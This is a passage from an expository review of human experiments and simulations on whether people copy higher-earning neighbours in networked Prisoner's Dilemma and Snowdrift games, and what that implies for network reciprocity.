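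A more direct test is to hide the neighbours' earnings, as Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) did in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* Their 144 participants played on four-by-four lattices for 50 rounds. All saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw the earnings. In both treatments, the chance of switching rose with the payoff difference, but it rose more steeply when earnings were visible. In the fitted model, someone whose neighbour had earned 10 points more switched about 44% of the time when earnings were visible and 35% when they were hidden.

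This is the best evidence that payoffs themselves matter, although Grujić and Lenaerts point out that an emotional reaction to earning less could look the same as imitation. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both treatments.

Watson and colleagues also found a small effect of payoffs, in data that included Snowdrift games. They compared statistical models of what people copied. The two best-fitting models both included copying the top earner and together received 61% of the statistical weight, while a model with no copying received 14%. Copying the majority fitted the data worst. But people's general willingness to contribute influenced the results far more than any copying did.

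### What this means for lattices and hubs

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, simulated players who behave like those in Madrid. Let c be the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round. A moody player cooperates with probability 0.38 + 0.62c after cooperating in that round, and with probability 0.15 − 0.1c after defecting. In a well-mixed population of moody players, cooperation has a stable equilibrium at 21% and an unstable one at 100%.

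The simulations also included some players who nearly always cooperate and some who nearly always defect. With 10,000 players, the level of cooperation was the same on a square lattice, a random network and a scale-free network as in a well-mixed population. Nobody in this model looks at earnings, so a hub's high income does not lead anyone to copy it.

The rule contains no payoffs, so it has no boundary at T = 1 and cannot predict what happens in Snowdrift. Its numbers come from a single game and would have to be measured again for others. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that networks may make no difference to cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whenever players ignore their neighbours' earnings. This would not carry over to Snowdrift, where Sysi-Aho and colleagues found in simulations that a lattice changed the level of cooperation under best response, which also ignores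 neighbours' earnings.

The Zaragoza experiment tested the effect of hubs by having 625 people play on a lattice and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* is the research group's account of the experiment. According to a reanalysis, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks.

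Most models of unequal networks would have predicted more cooperation on the second network. But the Zaragoza experiment was a hard test of the hub mechanism, which works best when S is above 0. There, S was 0 and the largest hubs had only 16 neighbours. The evidence that people pay little attention to earnings is therefore a bigger problem for the Snowdrift prediction than the hub experiment is.

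Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, report that people on fixed networks cooperated more than people in well-mixed groups. They attribute earlier failures to find this effect to payoffs that were too low. They argue that cooperation lasts if the benefit it brings to a neighbour, divided by its cost, is larger than the number of neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs to meet this condition, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, and expected 45% to 60% cooperation but observed 30% to 40%. The Zaragoza lattice also met the condition.

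People have cooperated more in experiments that let them choose their partners. Grujić and colleagues cite experiments in which cooperation emerged when participants could change partners often, and exclude such cases from their own conclusions. There is therefore more experimental support for models in which cooperators keep their links and defectors lose them than for models of fixed hubs.

### Copying over longer times

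Some modellers reply that laboratory sessions are too short. In *The Future of Social Experimenting*, a commentary on the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, Helbing and Yu (2010) argue that imitation probably takes effect over more than 25 rounds. Since spontaneous switching became rarer as the game went on, they calculated that cooperation could start to spread after about 40 rounds. They suggested running experiments for at least 60 rounds, or changing the payoffs so that cooperation would spread sooner.

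The later experiments in Madrid, Zaragoza and Brussels lasted 47 to 52 rounds without a recovery. This is evidence against the reply but does not refute it, because the predicted recovery appeared in simulations where players also played against themselves, and participants in these experiments did not. Helbing and Yu also point to studies in which smoking, obesity and cooperation spread between friends over years. But friends may resemble each other for other reasons, and these studies do not show that people copy whoever earns most.

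Another version of the reply is that people both respond to their neighbours and imitate them, but on different time scales. In *Evolutionary advantages of turning points in human cooperative behaviour*, simulated players first play 100 rounds, some of them as moody conditional cooperators. Each player then compares its total earnings with those of a random neighbour and, if the neighbour earned more, adopts the neighbour's whole way of playing. People would then react to their neighbours from day to day, while imitation would determine over much longer periods which types of people become common. The paper presents this as a source of theoretical insight, not a faithful description of human evolution, and hour-long experiments cannot test it.

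Other theorists have dropped imitation for some settings. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) uses introspection, in which a player compares its current strategy with another it could use, because a strategy that gives one player a high payoff may not suit another who faces different partners. The same reasoning applies to any network where players have different neighbours. Like introspection, the aspiration rule needs no information about other people's payoffs.

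This objection hardly arises in biology. A yeast cell that does better than its neighbour leaves more offspring nearby, and the neighbour doesn't have to notice. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues accept that lattices affect cooperation when payoffs represent reproductive success.
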